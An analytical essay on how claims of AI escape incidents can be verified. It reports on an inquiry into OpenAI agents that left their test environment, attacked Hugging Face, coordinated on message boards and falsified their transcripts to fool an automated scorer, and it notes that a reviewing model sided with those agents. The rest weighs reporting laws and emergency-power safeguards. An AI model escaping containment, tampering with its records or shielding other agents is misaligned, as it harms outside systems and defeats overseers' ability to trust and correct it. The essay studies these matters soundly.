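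OpenAI also limited the inquiry to June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, a question that became important in September, when OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations about its agents.

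The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the evidence improved greatly with each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | The investigators could not tell. |
| August 5–6 | The same set, about 285 in total | OpenAI later estimated that it held about 30 percent of the relevant activity. |
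| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | It held a little over 90 percent. |

The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. To test whether the final set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and believed that the agents that wrote six more were also in the set. This is a good test, though OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

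The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves, although they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

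Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the agents under investigation. It often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan.

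The investigators caught some of the model's mistakes late and expected that others remained. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a model from the company under investigation is also risky because a dishonest developer could alter it to hide evidence. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but investigators could guard against it by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model.

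### How independent was it?

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. They used the models for the analysis, so the free access probably mattered less than OpenAI's control over the text. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the report in response to OpenAI's comments.

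OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's account as a whole.

Critics argued that hardly any other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI could refuse to invite METR back after the next incident, which gives METR a reason to be lenient. Others objected to the tiny team, the narrow date range and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when OpenAI's date range left out the period in which the agents had begun to cooperate.

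METR admits part of this in a footnote, where the investigators write that METR depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They also praise OpenAI for sharing so much data during a busy period.

OpenAI's terms in 2026 were better than some METR had accepted before. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. If the investigators had refused the 2026 terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning.

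The published report also contradicts OpenAI's July statement about the agents' motive and describes its own weaknesses at length, so OpenAI evidently did not dictate the conclusions. The restrictions on scope are more worrying, because a reader cannot tell what the investigators would have found without them.

The inquiry provides fairly strong evidence that people did not stage the attack. The investigators found that all or nearly all the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and could follow many of the agents as they decided to join the attack. A forger would have had to produce about 1,300 long transcripts that agreed with tens of thousands of messages and with Hugging Face's own records. The inquiry provides weaker evidence about whether someone at OpenAI provoked the attack, because the investigators did not examine how the company trained the model or why staff let the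 tests continue.

### What a fuller investigation would need

METR published a more ambitious plan the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents like this one and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. Investigators would try to trace the behavior to its root cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded it. They would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

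The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the most thorough investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed. The August inquiry had staff interviews and, by the end, most of the transcripts, but it did not have the main model or its training data.

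METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. That approach suits a disputed incident, because the public needs to know quickly whether the agents are still running and what instructions they had, but can wait longer to learn what in their training made them attack.

Some of METR's critics wanted AI investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can examine a wreck without the airline's permission. Manufacturers can send engineers to help, but the board writes the report. It usually publishes its first findings within about a month and its conclusions after a year or two.

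### Officials, journalists and whistleblowers

State attorneys general can demand documents without an invitation. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* reports that Alabama opened an official investigation after the 2026 incidents. An AI system wrote that database entry, and it shows why automated summaries are a poor way to check incidents. It describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", so a reader could easily blame all three companies for an attack by OpenAI's agents.

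An attorney general's lawyers know how to investigate fraud, but probably few of them can interpret an AI agent's transcript. Most attorneys general are also elected, and a case against an unpopular AI company could win them votes.

Government AI institutes have the technical staff that most prosecutors lack, and some can test models before release. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, published an unflattering account of its own agents in 2026. But these institutes answer to ministers, and their access to a company's models may depend on the company's consent.

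Journalists can publish within a day, and one reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German wiki forum. But they cannot force anyone to hand over logs, so they depend heavily on victims and whistleblowers.

A developer's employees may know within hours that a claim about an incident is false. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so it might protect an employee who reported that the company had invented an incident. It offers less protection to an employee who knows that a government's claim is false, and it does not cover leaks to the press.

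The table gives a rough comparison.

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything | High | Low | Days for a first account |
| Victim | Its own systems | Varies widely | Fairly high | Hours to days |
| Hired forensic firm | What the client allows | High on break-ins, lower on AI behavior | Limited by its client | Days to weeks |
| Nonprofit evaluator | What the developer allows | High on AI behavior | Moderate, since it needs future access | Weeks |
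| Government AI institute | Often voluntary | High | Low if its own government makes the claim | Weeks |
| State attorney general | Can demand documents | Low on AI | High from the developer, but political | Months |
| Legislature | Can demand documents and testimony | Low on AI | Depends on who controls it | Months |
| Journalist | Leaks, interviews and public records | Varies | Usually high | Days |
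| Whistleblower | Direct but partial | High | Varies | Unpredictable |
| Foreign government | Its own networks and shared intelligence | High in a few countries | Depends on its relations with the accuser | Days to months |

Using more than one checker can make up for some of each one's weaknesses. A victim's records and a developer's transcripts are more convincing together than alone, as long as neither party based its account on the other's.

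### Five weeks too late

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, before the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed on what they would be allowed to examine. Their inquiry appeared on August 26, 36 days after the disclosure.

MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (July 31, 2026) reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar told a hearing that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a new AI bill "immediately" after the August recess. The recess happened to give the investigators time to publish first, but an official using an existing emergency power would not have to wait for Congress to return.

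The investigators were on OpenAI's premises for only six of the 28 days between the agreement with the company and publication. They used much of the rest to write and revise drafts, request more data and deal with OpenAI's feedback. They finished their last visit on August 16 and received the final redactions on August 24. A firm deadline for redactions might have saved several days.

But publishing much earlier would have produced a worse report. The investigators submitted their first full draft on August 1, when they had less than a third of the relevant activity. They discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. A short statement to Congress in early August could still have covered what the investigators knew about the agents' instructions and how much evidence was missing.

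### Why California's law did not catch the attack

Reporting duties could shorten the delay by making a developer tell someone about an incident before deciding what to tell the public. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so a report would have been due by August 4, but the law did not require one.

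The attack did not kill or injure anyone and fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining category was for models that deceive their developer. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

That exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI would probably still have had a good defense, because deception counts under the law only if it reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents tampering with their records were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

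State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. Lowering the harm threshold would catch more incidents, but officials might then miss a serious one among the many reports of minor misbehavior. A better test might be whether an agent gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems, which investigators can usually establish without judging the model's intentions.

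Other rules require faster reporting. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how far these rules apply to tests of unreleased models.

Even when a developer must report an incident, the public may not learn about it. Reports under SB 53 go to the state, and KQED found no law in force that required developers to disclose such incidents publicly, although California does require public disclosure from companies that lose customers' data. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. The other developers' silence was weak evidence that their agents had stayed contained.

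Confidential reports create a dated record that could later expose an official who exaggerated an incident, but they also give officials nonpublic information about real incidents that they could exaggerate. An independent body that received the same reports at the same time could challenge a misleading account.

### A claim the public cannot check

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the statement raised the same problem of checking as a claim about a rogue agent would. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

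Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery very differently. In July, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude found the flaw in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew it from consideration as a US standard.

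Outsiders could check Anthropic's claimed attack on the weaker version of HAWK without trusting the company. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

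In December, outsiders had neither code nor proof. The main confirmation from outside the United States came from Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were for the NSA.

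The NCSC has the expertise to judge the mathematics, and a proof is valid whoever supplies it. The agency's confirmation is strong evidence if its own mathematicians checked the work, but adds little if they relied on an American assessment. It is unclear from Whitehouse's public remarks which happened, so the public has to trust the NCSC much as it would have had to trust the NSA.

The lack of detail caused confusion. On December 2, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, but US agencies said in a joint statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that the mixed messages made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Eight technology companies supported the NSA's advice, but a company can endorse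 an upgrade without having seen the discovery that prompted it.

Secrecy had good reasons behind it, since criminals or foreign governments might use the methods before companies had replaced the vulnerable systems. Nothing suggests that the companies or the government exaggerated. Even so, the claim soon affected research. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026, updated December 7), Reuters reported that the NSA had already made the companies shut down AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. Such limits might keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they would also leave fewer people able to test the government's account.

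Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and cybersecurity, argues that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly. He wants NIST, the US standards institute, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it has reasons to keep a weakness secret.

A few trusted cryptographers from different countries could examine the work and announce only whether it was correct. The companies could also publish a hash of their papers now, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

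### When the government makes the claim

If the government announces that an AI is out of control, many of the organizations that would usually check the claim are no longer independent. A federal AI institute would have to contradict its superiors to dispute the claim. Forensic firms and evaluators may depend on federal contracts or security clearances, and officials could classify the evidence.

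The developer may be the best remaining check while it still controls its systems, as Anthropic did when it disputed the government's claim about Fable 5. After a seizure, outsiders would have to rely on former employees, copies of the logs and companies with similar models. Reporters could also question the alleged victims, such as hospitals that officials said an AI had attacked.

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see secret evidence, but they may receive only what an agency selects, as Senate committees did when they investigated the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Judges can also examine classified material in private, though they may hear only the government's explanation of it.

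Intelligence officers who know a claim is false can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general. If the inspector general finds it credible, the director of national intelligence must by law pass it to Congress within seven days. But the director can delay a complaint. In 2019, the acting director at first withheld one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from the congressional committees. In 2026, the director also leads the administration's AI task force, so a complaint about a false AI emergency could go to someone involved in declaring it.

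Foreign governments and international bodies are harder for an administration to silence. In early 2003, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's director told the UN Security Council on March 7 that the documents were not authentic. He was right, but the agency had no power to stop the war, and the US-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

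No international body is known to have a similar right to inspect an AI developer's records. An allied government might have samples from attacks on its own networks, but it might also rely on American intelligence, as the NCSC did in December. A rival such as China could have excellent evidence and still not persuade many Americans.

A permanent investigating board modeled on the NTSB could have a legal right to the evidence whether the accuser was a company or a government. The NTSB has investigated federal agencies, including the Army and the government's air traffic controllers after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025. But presidents appoint the NTSB's members, and Trump dismissed its vice chair a few months after the crash. Members of an AI board would need stronger protection from dismissal, and the board would need its own copies of the logs,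 which officials could not take away.

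## How much proof to require before acting

Officials who hear that an AI has escaped may have to decide within hours whether to act, but even an independent board with its own copies of the logs would need days or weeks to report. Waiting for proof could lose them their only chance to contain the system if the claim is true, while acting on a false claim could give control of a frontier developer to the people who made the claim.

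### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. The model usually behaves like a helpful assistant, but the company's safety staff fear it may soon be able to copy itself to an outside data center, and they do not believe they could tell if it was lying. Waiting might never produce better evidence here, because a model that can deceive its evaluators can also hide an escape. By the time outsiders confirmed an escape, there could be copies on machines nobody can find.

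Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that authorities should sometimes respond before anyone is hurt. They would allow this only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. But reporting a case mainly brings in more experts, so the rule is a good precedent for raising the alarm early but not for taking over a company early.

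The case for waiting for proof is that officials who act on unproven claims give power to anyone who can make one. A liar can explain the lack of proof by saying that the AI escaped and destroyed the evidence. A wrongful takeover may also be as permanent as a real escape, since a government can keep a copy of the AI's weights. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has occurred.

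*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* has the same dilemma. It reserves the most drastic step, shutting down critical infrastructure such as power supplies, for cases with "extremely high-confidence verification", but says in a footnote that officials may be unlikely to get it quickly.

### The break-even probability

A simple formula shows how much proof a given measure needs. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of acting on a false claim, and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is better when

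pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

In the following examples, the numbers are invented and the cost of an unnecessary 48-hour pause is 1.

| Measure | F | M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour pause | 1 | 20 | 1/21, or about 5% |
| Open-ended takeover | 50 | 20 | 50/70, or about 71% |

A claim with a 30 percent chance of being true would justify the pause but not the takeover.

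Lawyers and doctors use the same formula. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the legal scholar John Kaplan applied it to criminal trials, where F is the harm of convicting an innocent person and M is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If F is ten times M, a jury should convict only when it is more than 91 percent sure. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version, which compares the benefit of treating sick patients with the harm of treating healthy ones.

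M should include only the harm that the measure would prevent. If a takeover had an even chance of stopping the AI, M would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 83 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty in both the probability and the harms. If officials have already reduced p because a takeover might not work, as in the earlier five-part calculation, they should not also reduce M.

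Enormous stakes do not by themselves lower the threshold for acting. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) points out that multiplying the harms on both sides by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. But suppose an official persuades people that the harm of ignoring a real threat (M) is 5,000, while the harm of acting on a false one (F) stays at 50. A chance of about 1 percent that the claim is true is then enough to justify the takeover. Someone who exaggerates the possible harm can therefore justify almost any action with very little evidence.

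A government could guard against this by estimating the harms before an incident, when nobody knows who will benefit. But Somani and colleagues found that shared thresholds are missing, and without them, whoever announces an incident can also choose how much evidence is enough. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed seven warning signs, including deception and scheming, but officials would still have to decide how much evidence justifies a pause or a takeover. The shutdown proposals before Congress and in California also lack clear triggers, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

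Written criteria can fail too. When Gomez and colleagues tried theirs on ten real and hypothetical incidents, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded incidents involved a credible warning that people had failed to pass on.

### Why an easy threshold attracts false claims

The formula treats the probability as fixed, but people who might make false claims can adjust to the threshold. If a government will pause any developer on a 5 percent suspicion, a rival needs only a weak story to trigger a pause. More people will then make false claims, and a smaller share of all claims will be true.

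Suppose ten real incidents occur over several years, and a government can either pause a developer on weak evidence or first require records from an outside victim. As before, an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed incident does 20.

| | Weak evidence is enough | Victim's records required |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that qualify | 10 | 9 |
| False claims that qualify | 90 | 3 |
| Share of qualifying claims that are true | 10% | 75% |
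| Cost of unnecessary pauses | 90 | 3 |
| Cost of missed incidents | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost | 90 | 23 |

The stricter standard leads to about a quarter as much total harm as the weak one, because most people with a false story no longer make a claim. Under the weak standard, every pause still seems justified, since each claim has a 10 percent chance of being true and the threshold for pausing is 5 percent. But if a missed incident did 200 units of harm instead of 20, the total would be 203 under the strict standard and still 90 under the weak one. The prospect of false claims is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence for ordinary incidents, but a weaker one if missing a single incident would be catastrophic.

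Kaplow argues that a standard of proof should depend on how it changes behavior, including whether it discourages useful acts. An engineer who feared punishment for a false alarm might not report a real AI escape. Penalties should therefore apply only to people who knew their claim was false.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a related problem in cyberwarfare, where several countries might attack a defender who cannot be sure which one did it. When one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Countries are also more likely to imitate an aggressive country. Wolitzky told MIT News that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake."

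After the incidents of 2026, AI agents are also likely culprits, so a human attacker could more easily shift the blame to one. The comparison is imperfect, because the countries in the model fear retaliation and an AI agent may not. But Baliga and colleagues also found that a defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, and that the best policy may involve retaliating less when responsibility is especially unclear. A government could likewise announce that it will not take over a developer while it is unclear whether a person directed the attack.

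Officials have come close to acting on such mistakes. Baliga and colleagues recount that in 1998 the Pentagon first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack to the FBI, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate one. An AI company's security test could also be mistaken for a real attack.

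### Short pauses first, and more proof for longer measures

Officials should usually try a brief pause before anything harder to undo, because a pause requires so little proof. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar middle course in medicine, with one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test. A 48-hour pause is partly a test, because it gives investigators time to examine the logs.

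On September 11, 2001, US officials ordered thousands of aircraft to land without knowing whether hijackers had taken any others. They began allowing commercial flights again two days later. The shutdown was expensive, but it didn't give anyone ownership of an airline. AI developers can evidently survive short stoppages too. In late September, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

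A successful pause also raises the threshold for a takeover. If the pause prevents 15 of the 20 units of harm, a takeover can prevent only the other 5, and the threshold rises from 71 to 91 percent.

But a pause can waste time if copies of the model are already running elsewhere. It could also alert human attackers that investigators have noticed them. The most serious objection is that officials might impose one short pause after another, so the law should count repeated pauses as one long measure.

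Longer measures should require more proof because they do more damage if the claim is false. If a month of government control would do as much harm when the claim is false as inaction would do when it is true, officials would need to be more than 50 percent sure. They should need new evidence to meet this higher standard, since repeating the first report would add nothing.

The treatment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War shows what can happen without such a rule. In 1942 the US Army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. General John DeWitt, the commander there, justified the removal partly by claiming that people on shore were sending illegal radio signals to enemy ships. The Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found no illegal signaling, but the detentions continued for years. If the Army had needed stronger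 evidence to continue the detentions after a month, someone might have put the commission's findings before a judge.

Courts do not always make good use of a chance to test the government's evidence. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A standard of proof that rises can also expose secrets, because officials may have to show a judge how they obtained their intelligence. A true claim could fail if an AI had erased the evidence. Officials could then keep narrow restrictions on the model while they investigated, but they should not be allowed to take control of the company just because the evidence is missing.

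### Automatic expiry

An emergency measure that ends unless lawmakers renew it puts the burden on the people who want to keep it. In *The Emergency Constitution*, a paper about terrorism, Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) proposed letting the executive act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60, 70 and finally 80 percent of the vote, so a smaller and smaller minority could end it.

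South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A majority can approve the first extension of a state of emergency, but later ones need 60 percent and last at most three months. Ackerman notes that one large party could still win these votes alone. The Cato Institute proposed that US emergencies end within about 20 days unless Congress approves them.

Repeated votes did not quickly end the state of emergency that France declared after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. The emergency could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament renewed the emergency five more times. It ended in November 2017, after parliament had moved some of the powers into ordinary law. Several later votes in the Assembly also passed by more than four to one, so even an 80 percent requirement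 might not have stopped those extensions. Ackerman accepts that his system might allow a long emergency if terrorists kept striking, as they did in France.

Legislatures do sometimes end emergencies. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, Congress passed a bipartisan resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, but that emergency was already three years old.

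Regular votes take up lawmakers' time during a crisis and require showing them some of the evidence. A deadline could also arrive while the danger continues. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. Ackerman criticizes Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension whatever is happening, which invites officials to break the law. His own proposal avoids that problem by allowing further extensions, each requiring a larger majority.

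Some safety researchers would instead keep an AI shut down until repairs are made. For cases in which an AI acted too fast for its overseers and caused losses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes keeping the system off until people have audited its actions, dealt with the harm and redesigned the system to prevent a repeat. This makes sense after a real incident. But if the incident never happened, investigators could search indefinitely for a fault to repair, so such a shutdown also needs a time limit.

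An expiry date protects a developer's business better than it protects the model weights, because a government could copy the weights well within Ackerman's first two weeks. A law could forbid officials to copy or move them during that period.

### Separating the accuser from the new controller

A person who declares an emergency should not gain control of the company by doing so. In the Roman Republic, for example, a consul, one of the two chief executives, could appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis but could not choose himself. Ackerman writes that Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years and that none stayed beyond six months. He considers the system impractical today, but the incentive it gave consuls is still relevant, because they had to give up power to declare an emergency.

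American bank failures offer a modern example. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. The next day, California's banking regulator closed the bank and handed it to a federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which sold most of it to another bank about two weeks later. The regulator that declared the bank insolvent did not get to keep it, and splitting these roles between two agencies did not prevent a very fast response.

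A similar law for AI could let a security agency declare an incident but require a court to appoint an independent custodian for the developer's systems. Going to court might delay the response by several hours, and more people would learn secret details. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* describes the opposing view, that the presidency is always in session and has the knowledge and experience to act quickly. Another difficulty is that far fewer people can safely run a frontier model than can run a bank, and many of them work for the developer or its rivals. One answer is to let the president order a short pause without a court, and involve the court only when someone else would take control of the systems.

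### Preserving evidence and requiring an outside inquiry

Officials should preserve the evidence as soon as they act, because they may later have reason to change it. On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter jet was descending toward them, and US officials at first repeated that the aircraft had been descending, but the ship's own systems had recorded it climbing. The Navy's investigation acknowledged this, and the Pentagon published a version of the investigation's report in August.

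After an alleged AI escape, investigators would need the weights, the logs and the contents of the computers' memory, which may be lost when the machines are switched off. Copying them could delay a shutdown by minutes or hours. It also creates another copy of a possibly dangerous model for someone to steal. In a severe emergency, officials could reasonably cut the network connection first and copy the evidence afterwards. A custodian could hold the encrypted weights, with the key divided between several organizations.

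Evidence is of little use if only the accuser may examine it. The international aviation rules known as Annex 13 require a no-blame investigation after a crash and, as Gomez and colleagues note, after a near miss. Witnesses may speak more freely if the purpose is to prevent another accident. Similarly, under the European Union's AI code, a company that reports a serious incident does not thereby admit wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

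One weakness of the aviation rules is that the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, even when it may be at fault. In January 2020, Iran's military shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then led the inquiry into its own mistake. By contrast, after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands. If the US government accused an AI of escaping, it should have to hand the inquiry to someone else, as Ukraine did.

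Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry each time it is used. The government used it for nine days in February 2022 to clear protesters who had blocked central Ottawa. The commissioner who led the inquiry reported a year later that the government had met the legal standard, but a federal judge found in 2024 that it had not. The government had chosen the commissioner, which is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the inquiry also made public many internal documents and the prime minister's testimony.

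Ackerman would give opposition politicians most of the seats on the committee that conducts the final inquiry and on the committees that oversee the emergency while it lasts. They would have immediate access to every document and would decide how much to publish. The opposition might leak secrets or attack a justified measure for political gain, but it has a strong incentive to look for a false claim, and the governing party usually doesn't. No-blame rules should protect witnesses who admit mistakes, but not anyone who knowingly invented the incident.

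### Giving control back

If the claim fails, the government should return the company, its computers and its records, and pay for the damage. Without this rule, the government could keep what it seized even after investigators exposed the claim as false. Ackerman supports full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency, and the same principle could apply to a developer. A large payment would also make a false claim more expensive for the government, though taxpayers would pay instead of the officials responsible.

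Returning a company can take decades. In 1942 the US government seized General Aniline & Film, an American maker of chemicals and photographic film, because it believed the German company IG Farben secretly controlled the business. A Swiss company said it was the real owner and spent years in court trying to recover General Aniline. The two sides agreed in the 1960s to sell the business and divide the money. The government may well have been right about IG Farben, but it had controlled General Aniline for more than twenty years before the dispute ended.

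An AI developer could not wait nearly that long, because its models would be obsolete within a year or two. A law could require the government to return the company by a fixed date unless a court found the claim proven. Officials might object that the deadline would force them to release a dangerous model. A judge could address that objection by returning the company but keeping the disputed model switched off during the investigation.

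Copying a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse, because a government can delete its copy but nobody can prove that it has not kept another. The law could forbid officials to use a retained copy and protect employees who reported one, but neither measure would be certain to work. The proof required before copying weights should therefore be close to that required for a permanent takeover, even when officials describe the copying as temporary.
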